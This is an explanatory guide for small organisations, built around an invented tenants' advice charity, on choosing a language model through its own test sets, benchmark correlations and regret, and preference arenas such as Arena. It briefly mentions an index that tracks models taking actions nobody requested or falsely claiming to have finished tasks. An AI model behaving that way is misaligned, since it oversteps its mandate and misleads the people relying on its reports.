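# How Small Organisations Can Evaluate AI Models for Their Own Use

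## The choice a small organisation faces, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Any organisation with a bank card can now rent one of many such models, which differ in price, speed and the mistakes they make. Their developers and some independent testers publish many scores for them. Evaluating a model means giving it a set of inputs and judging the outputs to find out how well it does a particular job. Large companies employ people to do this. A charity, a town council or a ten-person firm usually does not, but it still has to choose a model.

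Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, an organisation in this position is a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a deployer as a person, public authority, agency or other body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. A provider develops a system or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The first formal amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the consolidated text of that date, which defines a deployer in the same words as before.

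The legal distinction between a deployer and a provider is not always clear. A charity that commissions a chatbot and offers it to the public under its own name may well count as a provider too. The Act applies to a deployer outside the European Union only if people use the system's output inside the Union. For choosing a model, it is enough to define a deployer as an organisation that uses someone else's model in its own work.

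### The deployer's question

A laboratory that has just trained a model wants to know how capable it is across many kinds of task and how it compares with rival models, while a deployer has only one task or a few. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 19 people who build products on other companies' models, distinguishes model-level evaluation, which mostly means benchmarks, from product-level evaluation, which covers the whole system in the setting where people use it.

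A tenant who writes to an AI advice service is using a configuration: the model together with its prompt (the standing instructions), the documents it can draw on, its tools and its settings. Even an excellent model will give bad advice if the document search retrieves the wrong leaflet. Some of the teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had plenty of test results but could not act on them, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document search or the model. This is the gap that the paper's title refers to. The obvious precaution is to keep everything else fixed while swapping models.

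Even with that precaution, a prompt that a charity has polished for months on one model may put every other candidate at a disadvantage, so it is worth adjusting the prompt a little for each one before the comparison starts. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 teams running AI agents, systems in which a model carries out several steps of a job, and surveyed 306 practitioners. It found that prompts and tests become tailored to one model over time. Some teams kept an old model running beside a new one because upgrading would have broken their workflow.

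The deployer's question, then, is which configuration does this job well enough, at what cost, and with which errors.

Somebody in the organisation has to decide what "well enough" means, because no published score sets that threshold. They need to choose what share of drafts must be acceptable, and which faults rule a candidate out however well it does otherwise. Cost includes the time people spend correcting the output. The teams in the case studies by Pan and colleagues mostly bought the strongest models they could get, because the bill was negligible compared with the wages of the doctors and senior engineers the systems supported. An average score can hide a serious error. A software engineer working on clinical notes told van der Maden and colleagues that a single wrong word can negate an entire report.

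### A tenants' advice charity

Our example is a tenants' advice charity with six paid staff, thirty volunteers and no lawyer. The charity and all its figures are invented. Around 400 tenants write to it each month about repairs, deposits, rent increases and eviction notices. A volunteer currently writes each reply using the charity's guidance. The charity wants a language model to draft each reply for a volunteer to read, correct and send.

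The guidance consists of four guides, one for each of those subjects, and a one-page referral list. A solicitor at a nearby law centre reviewed all five documents last year. The referral list names the situations that volunteers must pass to the law centre the same day, such as a court date within two weeks. The model will receive the relevant guide and the list along with each tenant's message.

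The three candidates come from different companies. Candidate A stands near the top of the public rankings and costs 6p a draft. Candidate B is a smaller, quicker model that costs half a penny. Candidate C is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and a hosting firm would run it for the charity at 1p a draft. At these invented prices, a month's drafts would cost £24, £2 or £4. That difference hardly matters, but correction time matters a good deal, because if one candidate's drafts each need five more minutes of correction than another's, the charity loses about 33 volunteer hours a month.

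A tenant could lose their home if a draft gives the wrong deadline for answering an eviction notice, or treats a defective notice as valid and advises them to prepare to leave. A draft might also suggest withholding rent until the landlord fixes the boiler, which the charity's repairs guide warns against because arrears give the landlord grounds for a claim. Or it might answer a long message about mould well but miss the last line, where the tenant mentions that bailiffs are coming on Thursday.

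Other faults, such as a stiff tone, a reply twice as long as it should be, or an unnecessary referral, are merely annoying. They waste time, but a volunteer can fix most of them. The volunteer's check is a weaker safeguard against the harmful errors, because a wrong deadline in a fluent paragraph looks the same as a right one, and a volunteer with forty messages waiting may not open the guide to compare.

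### The vocabulary of evaluation

Much of the evidence a small organisation sees about models comes from three public sources. A *benchmark* is a fixed public set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. In housing advice, it might be 500 multiple-choice questions on landlord and tenant law with a published answer key. A *leaderboard* is a public table that ranks models by one or more scores. The charity might find candidate A in first place on a table that averages ten benchmarks, only one of which covers law. A *preference arena* is a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, and the site's operators turn the votes into a ranking. A visitor might ask about a landlord who has kept a deposit and vote for the more reassuring answer without knowing which is legally correct. All three sources are based on other people's tasks, so they can rank models differently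 from a test on the charity's own work.

The remaining terms name things an organisation can make or set up itself. A *test case* is one input from the organisation's own task, with whatever is needed to score the answer. For the charity, this would be a real enquiry with the tenant's name and address removed, plus a note of what a good reply must contain. The test cases together form the *test set*. The charity might put together eighty cases, spread over its four subjects, and run every candidate on all of them. If a question has a settled answer, the note can include a *reference answer*, which is one known to be right, such as the deadline the eviction guide gives for a certain kind of notice.

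Most replies need more than a fact check, and for these the charity writes a *rubric*, a set of criteria for scoring an answer. The criteria might include whether the draft gives the deadline in the guide, tells the tenant to keep paying rent, and sends same-day cases to the law centre. Volunteers can score the drafts, or the charity can use a *model judge*, a language model that reads the enquiry, the draft and the rubric and gives a verdict on each point. Researchers often call this LLM-as-a-judge. A model judge is quick and cheap, but it has faults of its own, so people have to check its verdicts before relying on them.

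### How organisations choose now

The closest survey figures suggest that few organisations examine a model's performance before they commit to it. In April and May 2025, Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) surveyed decision-makers at 418 Australian organisations that were using or introducing AI. Of the 45 practices it covered, the least common was assessing a vendor's performance claims before adopting a model whose workings the buyer cannot inspect. Only 21% of organisations had done this, rising to 50% among the 50 with the highest overall scores. Regular, rigorous testing to make sure that models perform consistently was more common, at 34%.

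These figures probably overstate how much small organisations do. The sample excluded organisations with fewer than 20 employees, and those with 20 to 99 had adopted 13 of the practices on average, compared with 16 for those with 1,000 or more. Respondents were also reporting on their own conduct, and "assessed" could mean anything from running a proper trial to reading the marketing material critically. Monitoring a system after launch seems no more common than testing it beforehand. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that, of nearly 250 organisations that chose to take the same assessment online, 20% had robust processes for noticing drift or unintended effects in a live system.

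*AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports on an Australian government survey of at least 400 small and medium-sized businesses a month, 43% of which were using AI in the three months to February 2026. About half of the users checked what the AI produced before it affected a customer. Checking individual outputs is sensible, but it doesn't show whether another model would have needed less correcting.

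British charities have taken up AI faster than they have come to trust it. UK Fundraising's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (2026) summarises a survey with 807 responses, 71% of them from small charities. In the survey, 79% of respondents routinely used AI, but only 36% of the small charities had a policy on it. Civil Society's *Trust issues rise as charities’ AI adoption continues* (2026) reports that the share citing a lack of trust in AI tools rose from 15% to 35% in a year. In *AI adoption among charities shows no sign of slowing down*, Zoe Amar, who co-wrote the survey report, gave early results while responses were still coming in. Almost half of the charities worried about the quality and accuracy of AI answers, up from one in three the year before. None of these figures shows how many charities have tested a model on their own work.

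The evidence on how people choose a model comes from a handful of interview studies, mostly with people who know more about software than a charity's staff do. Twelve of the 19 practitioners interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues began with what they called a vibe check, trying the system informally with no fixed questions or scoring. Some looked at leaderboards to narrow the search, and three used a model as a judge. None ran a full suite of benchmarks, which one described as "bordering on useless" for this purpose.

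Specialists behave in much the same way. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer scientists about their use of leaderboards. Seven relied heavily on trying models out by hand, five chose on cost, and several preferred to wait until other people had adopted a model. Pan and colleagues interviewed engineers from 20 better-funded teams, who tried the most powerful models available to them and kept whichever did best on the job itself. Yet 15 of the teams had no fixed set of tasks with expected outputs. They depended on user feedback, monitoring, and trials that gave different users different versions. The other five built a test set, four of them from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. A charity with a folder of old enquiries also has material for a test set.

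The usual method is to try a few models and keep the one that seems best. Van der Maden and colleagues defend the informal part of this as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable software, and they are partly right. Informal testing works when the tester can recognise a good answer by reading it. One of their interviewees, who was building a creative-writing assistant, read lines of dialogue aloud to hear whether they sounded like the character. A volunteer reading a draft about an eviction notice can similarly tell whether it is kind and clear, but not whether the deadline it gives is right.

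### Three kinds of missing expertise

Organisations tend to name a lack of skills when they explain what holds them back. In the charity survey, 56% called limited skills the biggest barrier to adopting AI. The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) covers English councils, though only a third of them replied. Of those that did, 56% named a lack of staff capabilities as a barrier. Among the councils buying AI from outside suppliers, 58% had moderate or great difficulty understanding how to evaluate what was on offer. "Skills" here covers at least three different things, and a lack of each needs a different remedy.

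Domain knowledge means knowing what a right answer looks like. The charity has no lawyer, so nobody on its staff can say with authority that a draft has the law right. Fifteen of the 19 practitioners interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues worked with domain experts, including lawyers, and consulted them repeatedly as the product changed. The charity cannot afford that, but it can rely on its guides, which a solicitor has reviewed, and ask the law centre for a few hours to settle the answers to the hardest test cases. Once those answers are written down, a volunteer can check any number of drafts against them.

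Knowledge of measurement means knowing what conclusions a score supports. Suppose candidate A produces 41 acceptable drafts out of 50 and candidate B produces 38 (invented figures again). A gap of that size could easily be luck, and a housing solicitor is no better placed than a volunteer to judge whether it is. Knowledge of measurement also helps in checking whether two people scoring the same draft agree, and whether the test cases resemble real enquiries. None of this requires knowledge of housing law. A patient member of staff can learn the few rules needed to choose between three models, or a volunteer with some statistics can review the plan before testing begins.

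Software is the easiest gap to fill. Someone has to send the same eighty enquiries to three models under the same conditions and keep the 240 drafts in order. Products exist for this, but a spreadsheet is enough, and pasting by hand would take the charity perhaps two dull days. The interviewee with the creative-writing assistant, who worked in an organisation of fewer than five people, ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, put the results in a "gigantic spreadsheet" and scored each out of ten.

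A small organisation can easily buy the wrong kind of help. Evaluation software will run eighty enquiries through three models in minutes, but the charity still won't know which drafts give the right deadline. A solicitor who reads five drafts from each model can spot the legal mistakes in those fifteen, but five drafts per model are too few to show which model makes such mistakes more often.

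## Using public benchmark rankings to draw up a shortlist

The easiest way for the charity to pick candidates A, B and C from the many models on sale is to start with published benchmark scores. These scores separate strong models from weak ones fairly well, but they are much less reliable for predicting which strong model will do a particular job best. The top-ranked model is often not the best for that job. Choosing it anyway may lower performance by only a few points, but few studies report the size of this loss, and it could be large on an unusual task.

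### Rank correlation and regret

A rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same models. The common version, Spearman's, is 1 when the orders match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If no models tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6S ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks.

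Suppose the charity tried five models from a public leaderboard on 100 old enquiries and counted the acceptable drafts. The figures are invented.

| Model | Public rank | Rank on the charity's task | Acceptable drafts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 3 | 78 |
| W | 2 | 1 | 84 |
| X | 3 | 2 | 81 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 66 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 52 |

The differences in rank are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the sum of their squares, S, is 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. Even with a correlation this high, the model ranked first publicly comes third in the other ranking.

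Regret is the score a buyer loses by taking the leaderboard's top model instead of the best model for the task. Here it is 84 minus 78, or six points. At 400 enquiries a month, that means about 24 more drafts for volunteers to rewrite. Regret matters more to a buyer than correlation, which is based on ranks and doesn't show how far apart the models are. If V and W had merely swapped places, the correlation would have been 0.9, but the regret could have been one point or twenty. Nobody can calculate regret before testing, and a small test tends to exaggerate it because the best score is partly luck.

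### The evidence in favour of aggregates

The research group Epoch AI compared how models rank on different public benchmarks, using only benchmarks where every pair had at least five models in common. Across 17 benchmarks (15 in Epoch's description of its method), the median rank correlation between pairs was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Models that do well at maths therefore tend to do well at coding too, and whether two tests cover the same subject makes only a modest difference to how closely their rankings agree.

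In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) studied the same question using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. For 19 models with scores on five well-known benchmarks of knowledge, maths, coding and science, a single sum captured 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for human intelligence tests. If benchmarks mostly measure one general ability, a buyer loses little information by comparing models on one overall score.

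*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that staff at the Berlin company Bundesdruckerei built to help German public bodies choose a model. It tests 39 models, in German, on summarising documents, answering questions about them and listing their topics. Some of the datasets are public, and the team compiled the others from administrative material. A ranking based on the public datasets alone had a correlation of 0.914 with the full ranking for summarising and 0.877 for answering questions. The team concludes that public benchmarks already give a reliable basis for comparison.

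Those two correlations are somewhat inflated because the full ranking includes the public datasets. Even so, 41% of the models moved five places or more in question answering when the team left its own datasets out, and only six models were in the top ten of both rankings. The higher-ranked models, which a buyer is most likely to consider, moved the most.

### Why these figures flatter a shortlist

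All the agreement between the public and task rankings in the invented example came from Y and Z, two models that the charity would never have bought. Without them, the other three models have public ranks of 1, 2 and 3 and task ranks of 3, 1 and 2, so the correlation is −0.5.

Published correlations have the same weakness. Epoch AI itself warns that models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark. Its data for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank the newer model higher. An organisation choosing among this year's models is comparing a much narrower range, and Epoch expects benchmarks to disagree more when they cover only recent models.

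Krakauer's 90% figure is based on models ranging from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The paper acknowledges that the later models are better at everything than the early ones, which inflates the correlations. Krakauer also split the models by period, using four benchmarks. A single sum captured 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The second group contains four models, so the fall is only suggestive.

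Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar result from a broader dataset of benchmarks created since 2023. The strongest pattern explained only about half of the variation in scores. The next strongest, which was borderline significant, combined strength at multi-step computer work with weakness at vision and advanced maths. The five models that showed it most were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Developers have different priorities, and two models with the same total score can have different strengths.

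### When the overall winner is not the best model for the job

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested models on exam questions from 86 countries in 91 languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy on the original-language questions, but it came first in only 55 languages. In the other 36, some other model scored higher, though the lead was statistically significant in just eight. The models ranked in much the same order from one language to the next. A buyer who chose the overall winner would seldom have made a demonstrable mistake, and shortlisting the top three or four would have been even safer.

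The sub-scores in the same study are more useful to the charity than the total. One group of questions covers topics where the answer depends on the country, such as speed limits and civil procedure, and housing law also varies by country. Claude Opus 4.7 trailed the winner by 5.2 points overall but by only 1.8 points on these questions. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini trailed by 9.6 points overall and by 12.9 points on these questions. The charity gives its model a guide to work from, so the model has to recall less than it would in an exam, but the result is still a reason to check whether a small model such as candidate B applies another country's rules.

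An aggregate score seems to conceal more about models on reasoning tasks than on understanding tasks. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the variation in the scores of seven open-weight models. On understanding tasks, which are mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge, 66.7% of the variation came from some models being better overall, and 13.6% came from particular models suiting particular benchmarks. On reasoning tasks, which include maths problems and common-sense questions, the two shares were 12.7% and 46.3%. A reasoning model's overall strength typically moved its accuracy by about 6 points, and its fit with the benchmark moved it by about 12.

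The contrast is probably less sharp than it looks. Five of the nine understanding benchmarks are versions of one test, MMLU, in different languages or scripts, so a model that does well on one will almost certainly do well on the other four. Seven models is also a small sample for such an estimate. The charity's task resembles both groups of benchmarks, since the model must understand a guide and then apply it to a tenant's circumstances. Neither group tests whether a model can write a full reply.

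*MÖVE* has the most striking reversals in ranking. Mistral Small 3.1 came first on two of the four summarising datasets and 27th on a third, made up of Swiss court decisions. Its average still put it fourth overall. In question answering, the small model Qwen3 4B came first on short administrative passages and 20th on legal questions whose source texts averaged about 5,500 words. Dalerci and colleagues examined its answers and found that it made systematic errors when extracting information from the long texts. An organisation that plans to give its model a long legal guide should put more weight on the legal result than on the administrative one.

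The same study publishes enough scores to calculate some regrets. GPT-4o Mini had the best combined score without leading any of the three tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, its regret was 0.010 for summarising and 0.033 for listing topics, and the second gap was within the margin of error. It came eleventh in question answering, but the leader there was statistically level with 15 other models. A German ministry that chose the model with the best combined score would have given up very little performance on average. But these scores are averages over several datasets, and a ministry that only summarised court decisions could have lost more. The models are also old now.

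*Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (Ozaki, 2026) is a closer parallel for small organisations. It tested 20 open-weight models that fit on a desktop workstation, for journals that cannot send unpublished manuscripts to an outside service. No model led every task. The model that found the most planted breaches of a journal's rules (36 out of 40) came fifth of 17 at raising the points that real reviewers had made about a paper. It also got none of four journal abbreviations right when it had to look up references. A model about an eighth of its size got all four right but came tenth at finding breaches.

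Ozaki's results call for some caution because the peer-review task rests on a single paper, some models got more attempts with different prompts than others, and an AI system did most of the work under Ozaki's direction. Still, the lack of any link between a model's size and its score is hard to dismiss, because it held on all eight tasks. A short program with no language model found 31 of the 40 breaches, so ordinary software may deserve a place on some shortlists.

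*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) labels the individual questions in 54 existing benchmarks by subject and skill, so that a user can assemble a test for a particular application. Among 15 open-weight models, 29.5% of pairs ranked in a different order on science questions than on questions about art and sport. On a test assembled for a legal chatbot, the top two models from the general test swapped places. A buyer would have found the better model for the chatbot by testing both of them, but not by testing only the general leader.

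### Contaminated questions and faulty scoring

A public score can also misrepresent the ability it is meant to measure. Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, lets a model reproduce an answer it has already seen. The ranking might still hold if every model had seen the same questions, but a model that has seen more of them than its rivals gets an unfair lead. Buyers can rarely check for this, because training data is among the things that developers document worst, as Dalerci and colleagues found when they scored the published documentation. The same team used its own datasets partly as a precaution, but did not test whether any model had seen the public ones. About 78% of the questions in *INCLUDE-2.0* were previously unpublished, which makes contamination less likely. It is even less likely with the charity's old enquiries, as long as nobody has put them online.

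Scoring software causes cruder errors. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark cut off every answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the scoring program received nothing from it, and correcting the fault raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Another benchmark allowed GPT-5.4 so few words that the service rejected every request. Raising the limit slightly increased its score from 0.3% to 81.4%.

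When the team ran all the benchmarks under consistent settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Cybersecurity tests may be unusually fragile, and the team does not claim the same failure rates for other fields. But if a model that is strong elsewhere scores near zero on one test, a buyer should check for a fault in the test before concluding that the model is weak.

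### Drawing up the shortlist

The charity first applies the conditions that no score can override, so that nobody has to read drafts from models it can't use. The main condition is privacy, because tenants write about debts, illness and sometimes violence at home. The charity needs to check each supplier's terms to see whether the supplier keeps the messages, whether it trains models on them and in which country it processes them. Unacceptable terms rule out a model even if it tops every ranking. Open-weight models widen the choice, because the charity can pick the firm that hosts them.

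The next criterion is price, which can differ widely between models with the same score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In September 2026, on version 4.3 of the index, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 53 points. Claude Opus 5 had 51, and two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had 42 and 36. GPT-6 Astra cost only about 40% as much per task as Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

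The savings are much larger further down the rankings. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on an index of business tasks, but cost $3.48 per task compared with $0.03. Whether 12 points are worth paying about a hundred times as much depends on what a mistake costs and who has to correct it.

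A buyer can sometimes save money by keeping the same model and lowering its effort setting. Many models have this setting, which controls how much text they produce while working out an answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 at its highest setting, at $3.76 per task, and 65 at the next one down, at $2.72. Those scores come from an earlier version of the index. The model's score fell from 66 to 53 when the index changed, so scores from different versions are not comparable. The rankings also go out of date quickly. By November, Artificial Analysis ranked a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, second.

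An index's cost per task doesn't show what a reply to a tenant will cost. The simplest way to find out is to send ten typical enquiries through each model and look at the bill. The charity's bills are too small for price to rule out any model. But at the same invented prices, a service with 400,000 enquiries a month would pay £24,000 for A and £2,000 for B, and might well drop A at this point.

Speed or language can also rule out a candidate. A volunteer who opens a message and waits for the draft will not put up with a two-minute delay, but a slow model is acceptable if the charity prepares the drafts before volunteers arrive. If some tenants write in Polish or Bengali, the charity should look for scores in those languages rather than infer them from a total score in English.

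For the remaining models, the most informative public evidence is the sub-score closest to the job. The charity would look for results on answering questions from a supplied document, preferably a long legal one, and would give little weight to competition maths. Two or three such scores from different testers are better than one, because a scoring fault can often distort a single benchmark. If no sub-score is close to the job, an aggregate score is a reasonable substitute. Rankings built from visitors' votes measure something different and need separate treatment.

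Whichever score the charity uses, it should group the ranked models into tiers. If the tester publishes margins of error, models whose margins overlap belong in the same tier. If not, models within about five points of each other can be grouped together. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, pairs of models within five points of each other overall typically differed by 4.7 points on individual subjects, so a smaller overall lead is weak evidence of which model is better at a given subject. This finding comes from 15 open-weight models and one set of tests scored by accuracy, so the five-point threshold is only a rule of thumb. Applied to the September index, it would put Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in the same tier, and the charity could choose among them on price and privacy terms.

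At least one place on the shortlist should go to a cheap model, even if its public scores are unimpressive. In *MÖVE*, small models ranged from the best in the benchmark to the worst, depending on the model and the task, while large ones clustered near the top. Reputation is therefore a poor guide to a small model, and testing one is more informative. Including a cheap model also shows what the extra money buys. If volunteers accept nearly as many drafts from the cheaper candidate B as from candidate A, the charity learns that paying more would improve its own drafts very little, which it could not have learned from a leaderboard.

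The charity chooses its three candidates this way, with A from the top tier, B as the cheap option and C as the open-weight one. Each extra candidate would give volunteers another eighty drafts to read, one for each enquiry in the test set. They would probably learn less from a second model in A's tier than from reading the first three models' drafts more carefully.

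## What preference arenas measure and when they mislead

Some of the best-known rankings of language models come from preference arenas, which order models by visitors' votes instead of checking answers against an answer key. The largest, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and took its current name in January 2026. A high score there is good evidence that people like a model's answers, but weaker evidence that the answers are right. The gaps between the leading models are usually too small to guide a purchase.

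### From a vote to a score

A visitor to Arena types any question and sees the answers of two unnamed models side by side. The visitor then picks one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 and found that visitors picked a winner in 72.5% of them.

A plain win rate would be a poor basis for a ranking, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves for rating sports teams. It gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ and sets the chance that i beats j at

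P(i beats j) = πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose voters prefer model A to model B by three to one, and B to C by two to one. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit both results, and they imply that A would beat C in six votes out of seven, even if voters never compared the two directly. The inference fails if the two comparisons tested different abilities. If A beat B on coding questions and B beat C on grammar questions, those votes don't show whether A writes better prose than C.

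Arena converts the strengths into scores on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two models' scores, then

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) ÷ 400))

For a gap of 50 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.125), or about 0.75, and 1 ÷ 1.75 is 57%. The same calculation gives the following results for other gaps.

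| Gap in points | Share of votes the higher model should win |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A tie counts as half a win for each model. Only the gap between two scores is meaningful, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. A lead that looks large can be modest in practice. A model 100 points ahead of another still loses to it in 36 of every 100 votes.

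### Arena's size and business

Arena had more than 10 million visitors a month in June 2026, and had collected 700 million conversations and 82 million votes in total, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*, a short profile of the company. Arena no longer ranks only chat answers. About a month before those figures came out, it launched an Agent Mode for work that takes a model several steps. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, the mode was already handling five million turns a month.

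HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena now measures factual accuracy as well as preference, and that it released an Alignment Index in October. IT之家's Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) says the index covers whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes statements to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task. A ranking by accuracy would be more useful to an advice charity than one by popularity, but its value would depend on how Arena determines what is accurate. The index's first results are preliminary.

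Arena earns part of its revenue from the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling model developers and other businesses a service called AI Evaluations, which uses visitors' feedback to analyse a model's performance in detail. By June 2026 the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*). Sacra notes that customers pay by volume, so Arena earns more when developers test more. The company therefore has a commercial reason to welcome heavy private testing, which its critics want it to limit.

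None of these reports suggests that a developer can buy a higher score. Arena has also published its ranking software and a fraction of its votes. Outsiders can use these to check the method, but they would need the remaining votes to recompute the live table.

### Advantages for large developers

In spring 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues accused Arena of favouring a few big companies. A developer could enter many versions of a model under anonymous labels and publish a score only for the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) combined records of two million votes on 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in a single month before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten over three months. The paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, which builds models that Arena ranks.

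Picking the best of many variants raises a score in two ways. Every score contains some random error, so the top score is probably partly luck, and some variants please voters more than others. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain fades as new votes come in.

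LMArena's figure is believable as an estimate of the effect of luck alone. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the random error in a score is about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would score roughly 14 points too high. Fresh votes correct that error but don't remove a real difference between variants. LMArena doesn't want them to, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The disagreement is about what "best" means. A developer that follows the votes will release the variant that Arena's visitors like most, which may not be the one that interprets a housing guide most accurately.

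Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is only noise. This is correct, and a good reason not to read much into a difference of a few places in the ranking.

Testing on the site also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all prompts, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% of its statistics, whereas it took the paper to claim 8.8%. This part of the dispute is mostly about definitions, because the paper counts fully open-source models separately from open-weight ones, and its two shares add up to 38.6%.

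Old prompts are useful to a developer because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the effect of training on such data, Singh and colleagues trained a small model three times, changing only the share of Arena data in the training material. They then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The model won 23.5% of the comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% with 70%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the training had improved its answers to the sort of question Arena's visitors ask without making it more knowledgeable.

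LMArena fairly pointed out that a model judge had decided those comparisons, so they do not prove a gain among human voters. The finding still matters because Arena-Hard is designed to predict the site's ranking and does so very closely.

For a buyer, the Llama 4 release was more worrying than any simulation. Meta entered a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental in LMArena's ranking but released a different version for download, so anyone who chose Llama 4 for its score would have received a model that voters had not rated. LMArena's statement, reproduced on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025), describes the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and says Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the votes for inspection and promised to add the downloadable version to the ranking.

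Arena's current rules, dated 30 April 2026 and set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, address that case. The table lists only models the public can use. A developer that wants a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and release the model within two weeks. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired, which was one of the critics' requests.

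The rules on private testing have changed less. Developers may still test several variants, as Arena's capacity allows, and withdraw those they don't like. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a fixed limit, such as three at a time, and to publish every score. Arena instead marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after its release. This removes the benefit of a lucky score, but large developers keep the other advantage, and Arena still shares the conversations from their private tests with them.

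### Narrow leads and manipulated votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model in a set of older Arena data. Removing two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) was enough. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Without those two losses, it overtook GPT-4-0125-preview for first place.

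This is less serious than it sounds, because the two leaders were versions of the same company's model and almost level, so a buyer would have lost almost nothing by picking the wrong one. Huang and colleagues also searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, and chance would rarely remove those votes. Basketball ratings are nearly as sensitive, since removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team.

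*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the analysis to other kinds of vote changes. Carefully chosen changes to under 1% of the votes could again change which model came first in the main AI rankings, but random changes barely affected the order. The margins of error are more trustworthy than the ranks, because moving a lower model far enough above a higher one that their margins no longer overlapped took, on average, about 13 times as many changes as swapping their places.

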